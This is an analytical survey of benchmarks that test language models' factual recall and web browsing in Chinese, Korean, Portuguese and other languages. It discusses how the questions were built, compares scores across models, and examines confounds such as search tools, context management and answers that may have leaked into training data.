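Going through English can fail when a question contains a name with no settled English form. Asked in Japanese which company built the Preconsa district, the model changed the name to "Prikon" when it switched to English and found nothing. When it chose Spanish instead, it restored the spelling and named the builder, Promotora de Construcciones, S.A., or PRECONSA. The restored name nearly gives the answer away, so the model may have guessed well rather than recalled the fact. In another case, the model placed an Argentine lawyer at the University of Buenos Aires, the obvious guess, when it used English, but gave the right university, La Plata, when it used Spanish. Diskind and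 colleagues picked these examples because English had failed, so the examples don't show how often English fails.

Asking the model many times helps further, but it then has to pick the right answer. When the model made 13 attempts in languages it chose itself, at least one answer was right for 81.7% of the questions, but its final choice was right for only 59.3%. A single search may well cost less than 13 attempts and can also find facts the model never learned.

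### Reasoning and further training

Reasoning before answering can help a lot, but it can't recover a fact the model never stored. In *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a transfer score of 44.9% with reasoning switched off and 66.0% with it on. Diskind and colleagues switched off this model's built-in reasoning, so choosing a language may help less with models that reason by default.

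Further training has had mixed results. *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers* reports that two small Llama models did better on a Harry Potter quiz in several languages, including English, after training on general text that switched between languages. The quiz was multiple-choice and on a world-famous subject, so the result is weak evidence of whether such training helps with obscure local facts.

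von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, tried a short period of extra training on parallel texts in 12 languages. It helped a mainly English model slightly but made an already multilingual one worse. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* is more hopeful about training models on examples of good reasoning, and expects the largest improvements for languages with little training text and a different script from the source. Such training helps only with facts the model has already stored, so a developer should first run the parallel-question test to see how many there are.

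## Testing web browsing in Chinese

BrowseComp-ZH, which Zhou and colleagues published in April 2025, tests how well models can browse the web in Chinese to find facts they never stored, which may take more than one search. Its 289 questions cover film, art, geography, medicine and seven other subjects. Most models now score higher on the benchmark than on the English BrowseComp, though that doesn't show that they browse better in Chinese.

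### Writing and checking the questions

Ten annotators with master's degrees or doctorates wrote the questions. Each picked at least five subjects and chose short, checkable answers such as a name, a date or a title. Following BrowseComp's design, they then wrote a question for each answer using conditions about time, place or category, and recorded a source that linked the conditions to the answer.

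For the first-page check on Baidu, Bing and Google, the writers tried three sets of keywords on each search engine. This produced 480 drafts, which then went through two more checks:

| Check | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | | 480 |
| Another annotator found the answer within 10 minutes, using only search engines | 76 | 404 |
| A different answer also met all the conditions | 115 | 289 |

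For the last check, Zhou and colleagues collected answers from the AI systems that had done best on the 404 questions, including OpenAI's Deep Research, Perplexity, Doubao, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 28% of the questions, annotators found an answer that differed from the reference answer but was also right. Other systems might have produced more, so some of the 289 remaining questions probably still have a second right answer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee each question has only one.

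This check also favours the systems that took part in it. If o1 gave a valid alternative answer, the question was removed instead of counting against o1. DeepSeek-R1 isn't on the list of systems, so its valid alternative answers may have been marked wrong. The listed systems were already ahead, but the check may have widened their lead.

### A sample question

One of the two published samples asks for the title of a well-known Chinese television drama. It gives three clues:

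- The actress in the second female role entered show business in 1993.
- The current husband of the female lead comes from Huzhou, a city in Zhejiang province.
- The male lead appeared on the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's New Year show, six years later.

The answer is 父母爱情 (*Love of Parents*).

None of the clues names anyone, and thousands of pages would match "entered show business in 1993". The husband's home town is probably the most useful clue. An agent could search for actresses with husbands from Huzhou, list the dramas in which each played the lead, and look up the other two actors in each cast. That could easily mean opening dozens of pages, whereas checking *Love of Parents* takes only the cast list and a few biographies.

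The third clue is difficult because the question doesn't say what "six years later" refers to. It could mean six years after the actress's debut, which would be 1999, or six years after the drama. Zhou and colleagues list unstated references among the features of Chinese that make keyword searches fail. Unstated references can also make a question ambiguous, and an agent that chose the wrong reading could reject the right drama.

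A model can also skip most of this work by guessing a famous drama and checking its cast. The answer to the other sample is even easier to guess. It is a type of painting that arose in the Yuan dynasty and became popular in the late Qing. A famous painter supposedly invented it after drinking, and a province put it on its heritage list between 2010 and 2015. An encyclopedia article on the answer, 锦灰堆 ("heaps of brocade and ash"), would probably mention most of these clues, so a model that has learned the article may recognise the subject without searching.

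### Scores in April 2025

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from memory and nine search products. Newer systems have since overtaken all of them. These are some of the results:

| System | How it answered | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | Repeated search | 42.9% | 9 |
| o1 | From memory | 29.1% | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | From memory | 27.3% | 59 |
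| Doubao (Deep Search) | Repeated search | 26.0% | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | From memory | 23.2% | 59 |
| Perplexity (Research) | Repeated search | 22.6% | 53 |
| Yuanbao | One search | 12.2% | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | From memory | 8.7% | 72 |
| Kimi (Deep Think) | One search | 8.0% | 58 |
| DeepSeek (Deep Think) | One search | 7.6% | 65 |
| GPT-4o | From memory | 6.2% | 73 |
| DeepSeek (Standard) | One search | 4.8% | 66 |

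Only one of the nine search products scored higher than o1 did without web search. Training on these questions can't explain o1's score, because OpenAI released o1 before the test existed. Reasoning probably helped, since it lets a model generate candidate answers and check them against the question's conditions. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.5 points higher than the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3.

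Zhou and colleagues also write that search makes calibration worse. This seems true for DeepSeek, but their results don't support it as a general rule, because Deep Research had by far the lowest calibration error of all the systems.

### Why high scores from memory matter

If a model can answer a question from memory, a right answer with search on doesn't show that it can browse. The problem affects both English and Chinese tests, but it may well be worse in Chinese. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports closed-book scores for six recent models. The highest were 44.5% on the English BrowseComp, for MiniMax M2.5, and 62.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, for Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 got 25.5% on the English questions of BrowseComp-Plus.

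A question counts as right in these scores if any of four attempts was right. A model with a one-in-four chance of answering a question correctly would get credit for it 68% of the time, so Kimi's 62.0% isn't comparable with o1's 29.1% from a single attempt. Kimi's Chinese and English scores can still be compared with each other, because both count the best of four attempts. The gap between them may exist because the Chinese questions ask about better-known facts, or because Kimi's Chinese developer, Moonshot, trained it on more Chinese text. Kimi could also have seen the questions in training, since they had been public for about a year.

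The researchers then looked at how models searched for answers to the English questions in BrowseComp-Plus. More than half of the search queries began with the model's own guess, such as a candidate's name, that hadn't appeared in earlier search results. When a search did return a document supporting the answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The researchers conclude that models mostly use search to confirm their existing guesses.

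They also removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. The average score of six models fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it, again counting the best of four attempts. Bad search results may have made models abandon right answers, but different instructions could also explain some of the drop. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess, while the default search prompt told them to note uncertainty and avoid unsupported speculation. A model that followed the search prompt might reasonably hold back an answer it couldn't confirm.

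One way to stop models from answering from memory is to ask about events that happened after their training. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 English questions that each depend on a fact published in the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without search and between 28.0% and 43.2% with it. People found the questions about as hard as those in BrowseComp, solving 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones.

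*EvoBrowseComp* (2026) tests English and Chinese the same way, with 400 questions about new facts in each language. AI agents write the questions, so new ones can replace them as they age. Even the best models scored below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them. For someone in China asking about recent events, these results are more relevant than a score of 75% on BrowseComp-ZH.

### Did search make DeepSeek-R1 less accurate?

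DeepSeek-R1 answered 67 of the 289 questions correctly (23.2%) from memory and 22 (7.6%) with search. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unreliable pages overrode the model's more accurate internal knowledge.

The explanation is plausible, but search wasn't the only thing that changed between the two scores:

| | 23.2% | 7.6% |
|---|---|---|
| System | The R1 model | DeepSeek's consumer chat product in Deep Think mode |
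| Search | None | One round |
| Instruction about missing information | Answer from your own knowledge instead of refusing | None |
| Extracting the answer | A program | A person |
| Grading | GPT-4o | A person |

The instruction could matter a great deal. Without it, the product might often have said that it couldn't find the answer, even when R1 would have guessed correctly.

The calibration errors are some evidence against the idea that the product mostly admitted failure. If its stated confidence was higher than its accuracy in every confidence band, its average confidence was about 73%, the sum of its 7.6% accuracy and its 65-point calibration error. A product that mostly admitted failure would be unlikely to state such high confidence, unless Zhou and colleagues left those responses out of the calculation. It seems more likely that the product gave many confident wrong answers, which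 would fit their explanation.

DeepSeek's standard mode also scored lower with search (4.8%) than DeepSeek-V3 did from memory (8.7%). Without search, R1 was 14.5 points ahead of V3, but with search the Deep Think mode was only 2.8 points ahead of the standard mode. The gap would shrink if both modes took their answers from the same poor pages, because R1's better recall would then help little. Something in the product itself, such as its hidden instructions or the filter DeepSeek applies to its official service, could also have lowered both modes' scores.

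A controlled comparison would run the same version of R1 several times each with and without search results, keeping the instruction to answer, the sampling settings and the grader the same. The tester would also save the search results and examine the questions that R1 got right only without search. If the saved pages support R1's wrong answer, they probably caused the error. If they contain the right answer, R1 failed to use it. If they are irrelevant, the extra text itself may have caused the error. This experiment is still possible because anyone can download R1's weights.

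### One search or many

On BrowseComp-ZH, the three products that Zhou and colleagues identify as searching repeatedly scored between 22.6% and 42.9%, while those that searched once scored between 4.8% and 12.2%. Repeated searching should help with questions that need several facts, but the products also used different models, so the number of searches can't explain the whole gap.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) later compared the two methods on a single model, V4-Pro, which answered questions both as a browsing agent and with ordinary retrieval. On 168 hard factual questions, the agent's answer was better 102 times and worse 33 times, with 33 ties. On 196 easy ones, it was better 110 times and worse 43 times. Repeated search usually helped, though only slightly more often on hard questions than on easy ones. DeepSeek made these comparisons itself, and the answer judged better was not necessarily correct.

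An agent's accuracy also depends on how it organises its work. In *MARINE*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on BrowseComp-ZH with its reasoning mode off. The model scored 26.0% with a single attempt. With a budget of nine attempts, it scored 35.3% by choosing the best of several independent answers and 40.5% by repeatedly revising one answer. Their own method, in which two agents at a time rework the best attempt so far, compare their findings and check any conflicts, reached 46.0%. At least one of nine independent attempts was right for 56.4% of the questions, so the model often found a correct answer that the selection method missed.

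DeepSeek reports a score of 65.0% for V3.2 on the same questions. A single model's score on BrowseComp-ZH can thus range from 26% to 65%, depending on whether the model reasons and how the agent works.

### Do models do worse in Chinese?

Two papers from 2026 list English and Chinese scores for the same models. *LiveBrowseComp* describes using the same agent for every model, with web search, a page reader and a code interpreter. The agent can take up to 250 steps, and each score is the average of four attempts. Huawei Cloud's *SearchArt* collects scores from developers and third parties and adds some from its own runs.

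The set-ups differ mainly in context management, which means clearing or condensing the agent's record of its work when it gets too long. In the simplest version, the agent deletes the whole record and starts again, so it can keep searching far beyond its normal limit. *LiveBrowseComp* doesn't use context management. Where *SearchArt* gives two English scores, the second is the score with context management.

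| Model | English, *LiveBrowseComp* | Chinese, *LiveBrowseComp* | English, *SearchArt* | Chinese, *SearchArt* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 78.2% | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 75.3% | 82.7% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 74.8% | 85.9% | 74.8% (third party) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 74.6% | 83.4% | |
| GLM 5 | 59.0% | 68.7% | 62.0%; 75.9% | 72.7% |
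| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 66.1% | 76.3% | 44.3% (Huawei's run) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 65.0% | 51.4%; 67.6% | 65.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 62.3% | 60.6%; 74.9% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | | | 54.9% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | | | 67.8% (third party) | 62.4% (third party) |
| SearchArt-27B | | | 70.1% (Huawei's run) | 74.4% (Huawei's run) |

All 11 models in *LiveBrowseComp* score higher in Chinese than in English, by 7.6 points on average. In *SearchArt*, several models score lower in Chinese, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But these two models have the same Chinese scores in both papers, and only their English scores differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 67.0% in English in *LiveBrowseComp* and 85.9% in *SearchArt*, so its Chinese score is 8 points higher than its English score in the first paper and 11 points lower in the second. The higher English score most likely reflects a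 better agent in the English run, so the reversal isn't evidence about the model's ability in Chinese.

Context management alone can determine whether a model scores higher in Chinese or English. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 13.6 points higher in Chinese when neither test uses it, but 2.6 points lower when only the English test does. Context management adds about 14 to 16 points to the English scores of DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5. Developers may also tune it separately for each test. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an agent that starts again after 72,000 tokens (word fragments) on BrowseComp but after 41,000 on BrowseComp-ZH.

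The *LiveBrowseComp* scores aren't fully reliable either. Seven of them in the table match those in *SearchArt* to the decimal place, which would be very unlikely if they came from separate runs of a browsing agent. Some probably come from developers' reports, in which case the models didn't all use the same agent.

MiniMax M2.5 has the largest discrepancy, with a Chinese score of 66.1% in one paper and 44.3% in the other. This 22-point difference is larger than the Chinese advantage of any model in *LiveBrowseComp*.

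Pairs of scores are more trustworthy when one team ran both tests in the same way, as Huawei did for SearchArt-27B, which scored 4.3 points higher in Chinese. Claude Opus 4.5 is the best candidate for a model that does worse in Chinese, since neither of its scores comes from its developer, but the scores may come from two different outside testers. There is little evidence that current models score lower on the Chinese test when the set-up is the same.

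### What a higher Chinese score can mean

The two tests have different questions, and the Chinese ones seem to be easier for agents. SearchArt-27B averaged 18.5 turns on Chinese questions and 37.6 on English ones. Qwen3.5-27B, the model it was built from, averaged 17.2 and 34.1. Fewer turns could mean that the pages were easier to find, or that the model had guessed the answer and only needed to confirm it. Either would raise the Chinese score, so a model could score higher in Chinese than in English even if it were worse at browsing the Chinese web.

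A model that answers 75% to 80% of these questions correctly can handle a good deal of Chinese material, even if it relies partly on memory. The score doesn't show how well it would answer questions about more obscure facts, or cope with parts of the Chinese web that its search tool can't reach.

The two tests also rank models similarly. Across the 11 models in *LiveBrowseComp*, the rank correlation between English and Chinese scores is 0.87, compared with 0.31 between SimpleQA and Chinese SimpleQA for an older group of 12 models. The eight models from Chinese developers scored an average of 8.0 points higher in Chinese than in English, and the three American models 6.6 points higher. Chinese developers therefore seem to have little or no home advantage in browsing, whereas Doubao had a large one on short questions answered from memory. Search may compensate for local facts that a model hasn't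 learned. The conclusion about home advantage is tentative because only three of the models are American and the origin of some scores is uncertain.

The gain from search in Chinese is harder to work out from these papers because Kimi K2.6's two scores use different measures. Its 74.8% with search is the average of four attempts, while its 62.0% from memory counts the best of four. On the English BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored 60.4% with search on average and 73.0% by the best of four. If Kimi's average and best-of-four scores in Chinese differ by a similar amount, its gain from search is about twice the 12.8 points between its two reported scores.

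The measured gain from search also depends on whether the model reasons in the closed-book run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 49.4 points higher with search on the English test, but the researchers had switched off its reasoning for the closed-book run. If it reasoned while searching, some of the gain comes from reasoning. *REDSearcher* (2026) recommends judging agents by this gain, which is sensible as long as search is the only difference between the two runs.

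Chinese scores are also becoming rarer for the newest models. *SearchArt* lists English scores but no Chinese ones for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6. English scores have kept rising, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 91.2% for Kimi K3 with context management. Comparing that figure with an older model's Chinese score would make Chinese browsing look much further behind than it is.

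### Errors and leaked answers

BrowseComp-ZH seems to have no published audit for wrong or leaked answers, but audits of the English questions suggest that one would be worthwhile. *BrowseComp-Plus* describes a BrowseComp question about a book whose author later returned to acting, when the author and the actor were in fact different people with the same name. *BrowseComp-Plus* left out such flawed questions, yet *FineVerify* (2026) reports 10 more errors in a sample of 200 of the questions it kept, including inconsistent clues or evidence and questions with more than one valid answer.

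At the same rate, about 14 of the 289 Chinese questions would be faulty. That could change a model's score by up to 5 points, more than the gap between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Chinese. The number of faulty questions could be higher, since many of the draft questions were ambiguous.

Some questions may also go out of date. The question about *Love of Parents* depends on who the actress's "current husband" is, so a divorce would make one of its clues false. An agent that checked the clues carefully would then have a reason to reject the right answer, while one that relied on older memory would still give that answer.

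The test can leak if a newer model has trained on the published questions and answers, or if an agent finds them online during the test. *REDSearcher* mentions overlap with the test as one possible reason why some agents score well without tools, but broad general knowledge would have the same effect. Testers could check whether a model trained on the test by seeing if it can complete the wording of the questions, as researchers did with SimpleQA. It also helps to block the pages that host the questions and to search the agent's record for any copies it opened elsewhere.

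## Testing web browsing in Korean, Portuguese and other languages

Three tests from 2026 measure web browsing in Korean, in Portuguese, and across 13 languages. Their scores depend heavily on the model's search tool and how the agent organises its work. On the evidence so far, changing either one affects scores at least as much as changing the language does.

### K-BrowseComp: 300 questions about Korea

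For *K-BrowseComp*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had Korean speakers write 300 questions that each take at least four steps or combine at least four conditions. One question starts from the poem in question 29 of a June 2018 mock university entrance exam and asks for the title of the thirteenth poem in the poet's tenth collection. An agent has to identify the poem and its author (Lee Su-ik), work out which of his collections came tenth, and find its table of contents. The writers could use only public web pages and had to avoid questions that required opening a PDF, a spreadsheet or an image.

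Every model used Perplexity as its search tool, with a limit of ten searches, and answered each question once. The last four models in the table are Korean.

| Model | Accuracy | Average searches when right | Average searches when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.7% | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.7% | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.3% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
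| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 12.0% | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 11.3% | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| K-EXAONE (LG) | 10.3% | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| A.X-4.0 (SK Telecom) | 5.3% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED Think 32B (Naver) | 2.3% | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Kanana-2 (Kakao) | 0.0% | | |

(The paper's search counts include 143 right answers for GPT-5.5, but its score and its results by subject both imply 137.)

Lee and colleagues describe these scores as a substantial drop from BrowseComp. The limit of ten searches could account for much of the drop. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored more than twice as high on both the English and the Chinese questions in *LiveBrowseComp*, where the agent could take up to 250 steps.

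They argue that a larger search budget wouldn't have fixed most errors, because models searched more when they got the answer wrong than when they got it right. But a budget that was too small would produce the same pattern, since an agent that hasn't found the answer keeps searching until it reaches the limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 9.8 searches on the questions it got wrong, so it must have used all ten allowed searches on at least about 80% of them.

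They also describe runs that failed for other reasons. In one, the model had to name a K-pop group that met several conditions. It searched for each condition separately but never checked which group met them all, and it answered Winner instead of Ladies' Code. More searches might not have helped there, but a few examples can't show how common such errors are.

The questions are also very hard for people. Four native speakers tried 30 of them with ordinary search engines and no AI, with 30 minutes for each question, and got one right. GPT-5.5 got 15 of the same 30 right, so its score of 45.7% doesn't mean that it browses the Korean web poorly compared with people.

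Results on a further 100 questions again show how much the selection rule matters. An AI system wrote these questions, and Lee and colleagues selected ones that GPT-5.4-mini could not answer. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0% on them, though it had tied for second place on the human-written questions, and GPT-5.5 scored 26%. People found this set easier than the human-written questions, answering 8 of a sample of 30. The researchers sensibly report it separately.

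### Why the Korean models score so low

Ko and colleagues found that earlier models from Naver and Kakao were among the best open-weight models at recalling Korean facts. In K-BrowseComp, newer models from the same companies came last. The reasons differ from model to model:

- Kanana-2 often wrote its search requests in a format that the test program couldn't accept, and it completed no browsing runs. Its 0% is a tool failure and says nothing about what it knows.
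- A.X-4.0 searched only once or twice per question. In one run, it put most of the clues about a historical official into a single query, found several plausible names and answered "I don't know".
- Naver's model made a reasonable number of searches but rarely settled on a final answer.
- K-EXAONE often found useful pages and then lost track. When a question asked about the creator of a free KakaoTalk emoticon, its first search found the right list of emoticons, but its later searches misspelled the characters' names.

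Size doesn't explain the low scores. Gemma 4 31B is about as large as Naver's model but got ten times as many questions right. K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters but did about as well as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion.

Poor browsing and faulty tool use therefore seem more likely causes than missing knowledge of Korea. But the test has no run without search, so it can't rule out gaps in knowledge. It also doesn't show whether the problem is specific to Korean. Running the same models on the English BrowseComp with the same limit of ten searches would help, because similarly low scores would point to a general weakness in browsing. As with MSQA, a tester could also give each model the question writers' source pages to see whether it can then answer.

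### MARCA: the same questions in English and Portuguese

*MARCA* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses 52 questions that ask for lists of facts, each written in both English and Portuguese. Most of the researchers work at Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company that develops the Sabiá models for Portuguese.

MARCA scores answers against a checklist. One question asks for a report on the film winners at the 82nd Golden Globes, and its checklist has 14 items, such as Adrien Brody's award for best actor in a drama. GPT-4.1 judges whether the answer satisfies each item, and the score is the share satisfied. An answer with 12 of the 14 winners scores 86%, while a test that graded the whole list as right or wrong would score it 0%. MARCA scores therefore aren't comparable with BrowseComp scores. They also measure omissions better than inventions, because an extra false claim doesn't lower the score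 unless it conflicts with an item on the checklist.

Some facts change, such as a researcher's citation count on Google Scholar. For these, a program looks up the current value when it grades the answer.

Almeida and colleagues ran 14 models in two agent frameworks. In the direct framework, one model does all the searching, opens the pages and keeps everything it has read in its input, for up to 40 rounds. In the other, a main model splits the question into parts and delegates them to subagents, which search and report back. The main model sees only what the subagents pass on. These are the scores of eight of the models:

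| Model | English, direct | English, subagents | Portuguese, direct | Portuguese, subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.6% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.7% | 88.1% | 85.5% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 83.1% | 73.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5% | 77.9% | 82.6% | 82.5% |
| Sabiá-4 | 74.3% | 83.2% | 69.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.8% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.8% | 70.1% | 58.5% | 59.8% |
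| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% | 71.9% | 63.1% | 73.5% |

Scores were on average 1.3 points lower in Portuguese across all 14 models and both frameworks. Some models lost points and others gained, with an average absolute change of 3.3 points. Using subagents raised scores by 3.3 points on average, with an average absolute change of 4.1 points. The framework therefore mattered slightly more than the language, and neither mattered much for most models.

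Some of these changes are due to chance. Each model answered every question three times in each setting, and the paper gives the standard deviation of the three overall scores. Going by those figures, random variation between runs would by itself produce average changes of 2 to 3 points. The standard deviations also don't account for how the scores might have differed if the researchers had written a different set of 52 questions.

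A few of the larger changes are hard to attribute to chance. Gemini 3 Flash scored 9.5 points lower in Portuguese when it searched directly, with standard deviations of only 0.8 and 1.6 points, but only 1.1 points lower with subagents. Qwen3-235B scored about the same in both languages when it searched directly, but 7.5 points lower in Portuguese with subagents. A tester who used just one framework would have concluded that only one of these models has a problem with Portuguese, and which one would have depended on the framework.

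Sabiá-4 did worse in Portuguese than in English in both frameworks, so a model developed for Portuguese showed no advantage when browsing in it.

The average loss in Portuguese may be small because many of the answers are also available in English. Almeida and colleagues suggest that some models translate the question and search in English, which works for questions about the Golden Globes but fails when only Brazilian sources have the answer. Parallel questions about Brazilian local government might well show a larger loss, or no loss for a model that searches in Portuguese.

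### HyperBrowseComp: three ways to search

HyperBrowseComp has 423 native questions, with 19 to 39 in each of 13 languages. Aji and colleagues removed 77 of the 500 candidates because models had answered them correctly without internet access. At least two models had answered 54 of these. Only one model had answered each of the other 23, but the answers, such as an exact measurement, were too specific to be likely guesses.

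The screening provides the only results without search in any of the three tests. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 68 of the 500 candidate questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 67, and the next best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, 24. No other model correctly answered 24 of the 68 questions that Gemini 3.7 Flash got right, and at most those 24 can be among the 423 questions that remain. Its accuracy without search on the final test is therefore 5.7% or less. Its best score with search was 31.7%, so search raised its accuracy by at least 26 percentage points.

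This figure may be too high, because the prompt seems to have discouraged models from answering from memory. The general instructions were to answer "using tools, not memory", and the version without tools added that search was off, so some models may have withheld answers they could have given. The selection rule also raises the gain.

Aji and colleagues then tested models with three kinds of search. Built-in search comes from the model's own developer. Exa is an independent search service, which gave every model the same tools for searching and opening pages. A model could take up to 25 steps with either one. OWL is a team of agents that all run on the same model. It has a browser that works from screenshots, and tools for examining images, video, audio and PDFs.

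| Model | Built-in search | Exa | OWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31.7% | 22.2% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.5% | 18.2% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.1% | 26.7% | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15.8% | | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11.6% | | |

Switching from built-in search to Exa lowered the two Gemini scores by 9.5 and 7.3 points and raised Sol's by 7.6. Sol was 12.5 points behind Gemini 3.7 Flash with built-in search but 4.5 points ahead of it with Exa. Each model graded its own answers, but this is unlikely to explain these differences, because overall accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points when three other models regraded everything.

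Aji and colleagues suggest that the Gemini models work best with Google's own services, such as Google Search and YouTube. The models also spent different amounts of time with each search tool. Gemini 3.7 Flash spent 130 hours on the test with built-in search and 23 with Exa, while Sol spent 20 hours with built-in search and 75 with Exa. Both scored higher in the setting where they spent longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception. It took slightly longer with Exa but scored lower. Some of the apparent effect of the search tool may still come from how much work the models did.

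OWL scored low partly because it failed to finish 93 of the 423 questions, which counted as wrong. It usually failed because it ran out of time or reached its limit on model calls. On the questions it finished, it scored 22.7%, close to the same model's score with Exa.

### Video and scanned documents or language?

One of the German questions begins with a video in which a YouTuber tries a new version of a truck-driving game and points out a speed-limit sign that matches one on a real street. The agent has to find that street, spot a bank a few metres back, and find in the bank's 2010 remuneration report which division had the second-highest operating profit, all of which is harder than reading German.

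The German score therefore can't be read as a measure of how well models browse in German. These are the results for two of the models in each language:

| Language (questions) | Gemini 3.7 Flash, built-in | Gemini 3.7 Flash, Exa | GPT-5.6 Sol, built-in | GPT-5.6 Sol, Exa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese (25) | 60% | 64% | 28% | 60% |
| Arabic (32) | 53% | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Filipino (36) | 47% | 31% | 25% | 36% |
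| Uzbek (19) | 42% | 26% | 26% | 37% |
| Chinese (34) | 41% | 41% | 24% | 29% |
| Telugu (34) | 35% | 12% | 24% | 32% |
| Korean (35) | 26% | 14% | 3% | 14% |
| Indonesian (39) | 23% | 10% | 18% | 15% |
| Javanese (35) | 23% | 23% | 14% | 20% |
| Russian (22) | 23% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Thai (39) | 21% | 3% | 13% | 13% |
| Spanish (35) | 20% | 23% | 29% | 34% |
| German (38) | 13% | 16% | 11% | 21% |

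With built-in search, Gemini 3.7 Flash did better in Uzbek and Telugu than in Spanish and German, which have far more text online. This is most likely because the Spanish and German questions are harder, and Aji and colleagues warn that difficulty may vary between languages. Chance also plays a part. With so few questions per language, 13 equally hard sets would typically produce a spread of about 27 points between the highest and lowest scores, compared with the 47 points observed for this model.

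Accuracy differed clearly by type of evidence. With built-in search, Gemini 3.7 Flash correctly answered 44% of the 41 questions that needed only ordinary web pages, 32% of those involving video, 29% of those involving PDFs, books or scans, and 17% of those involving images. (A question can fall into several of the last three groups.) If one language's questions all relied on ordinary web pages and another's all relied on images, a 27-point gap could appear even if the model handled both languages equally well.

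The published results don't break down each language's score by type of evidence. Anyone with the individual answers could do this, but 41 web-page questions across 13 languages is only about three per language. A test that separates the two causes would need enough questions of each type in every language.

K-BrowseComp tests browsing of web pages and excludes PDFs and images, but GPT-5.5 still got fewer than half of its questions right. Finding the right page and keeping track of several conditions is hard even with plain text, so video and scans aren't the only source of difficulty.

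Human scores on the same questions are another way to account for difficulty. Native speakers tried ten questions in each of Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese without AI, taking a median of 55 minutes per question. They got 6, 3 and 6 right, while Gemini 3.7 Flash with built-in search got 3, 3 and 7. Both did poorly in Thai, so the poor Thai results in the full test may be mainly due to harder questions. The model scored lower than people only in Indonesian, and that three-question difference could easily be chance.

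### Does the search tool matter more than the language?

Switching between built-in search and Exa changed three models' scores by 7 to 10 points on identical questions. HyperBrowseComp can't measure the effect of language in the same way, because each language has its own questions. In MARCA, which has parallel questions, switching language changed a model's score by 3.3 points on average. These figures suggest that the search tool matters more than the language, but they come from different questions and models, and MARCA changed the agent framework while keeping the search engine the same. A direct comparison would give the same agent parallel questions about local facts in two languages, using two search engines for each.

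Model rankings were more stable across languages than across search tools. In MARCA, the rank correlation between English and Portuguese scores was 0.97 for direct search and 0.92 with subagents, though high correlations are easy to get when models range from very weak to very strong, as these did. In HyperBrowseComp, Gemini 3.7 Flash came first or tied for first in 11 of the 13 languages when the five models used built-in search. When three of them used Exa instead, Sol came first or tied for first in nine.

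On HyperBrowseComp's 35 Korean questions, Gemini 3.7 Flash got nine right with built-in search and Sol got one. With Exa, they got five each. A company choosing a model for Korean users could therefore easily be misled by a score from a different search tool from the one it plans to use.

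## Separating the language of the question from the language of the evidence

A model that fails the Korean questions in a native browsing test may read Korean badly. Or it may read Korean well but not find a page with the answer, because none exists or the search engine ranks it too low. The score is the same in both cases, but improving the model's Korean would help only in the first.

Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by translating only the documents. The evidence then always exists in the language being tested, so a shortage of pages can't explain a lower score.

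### A fixed collection with translated evidence

The documents come from the fixed English collection in *BrowseComp-Plus*. OpenAI's o3 model received each BrowseComp question with its answer and looked for pages supporting each clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages, after which 830 of the 1,266 questions remained. To add distractors, GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and *BrowseComp-Plus* included the pages that Google returned for those. The collection contains 100,195 documents, with about six evidence documents per question.

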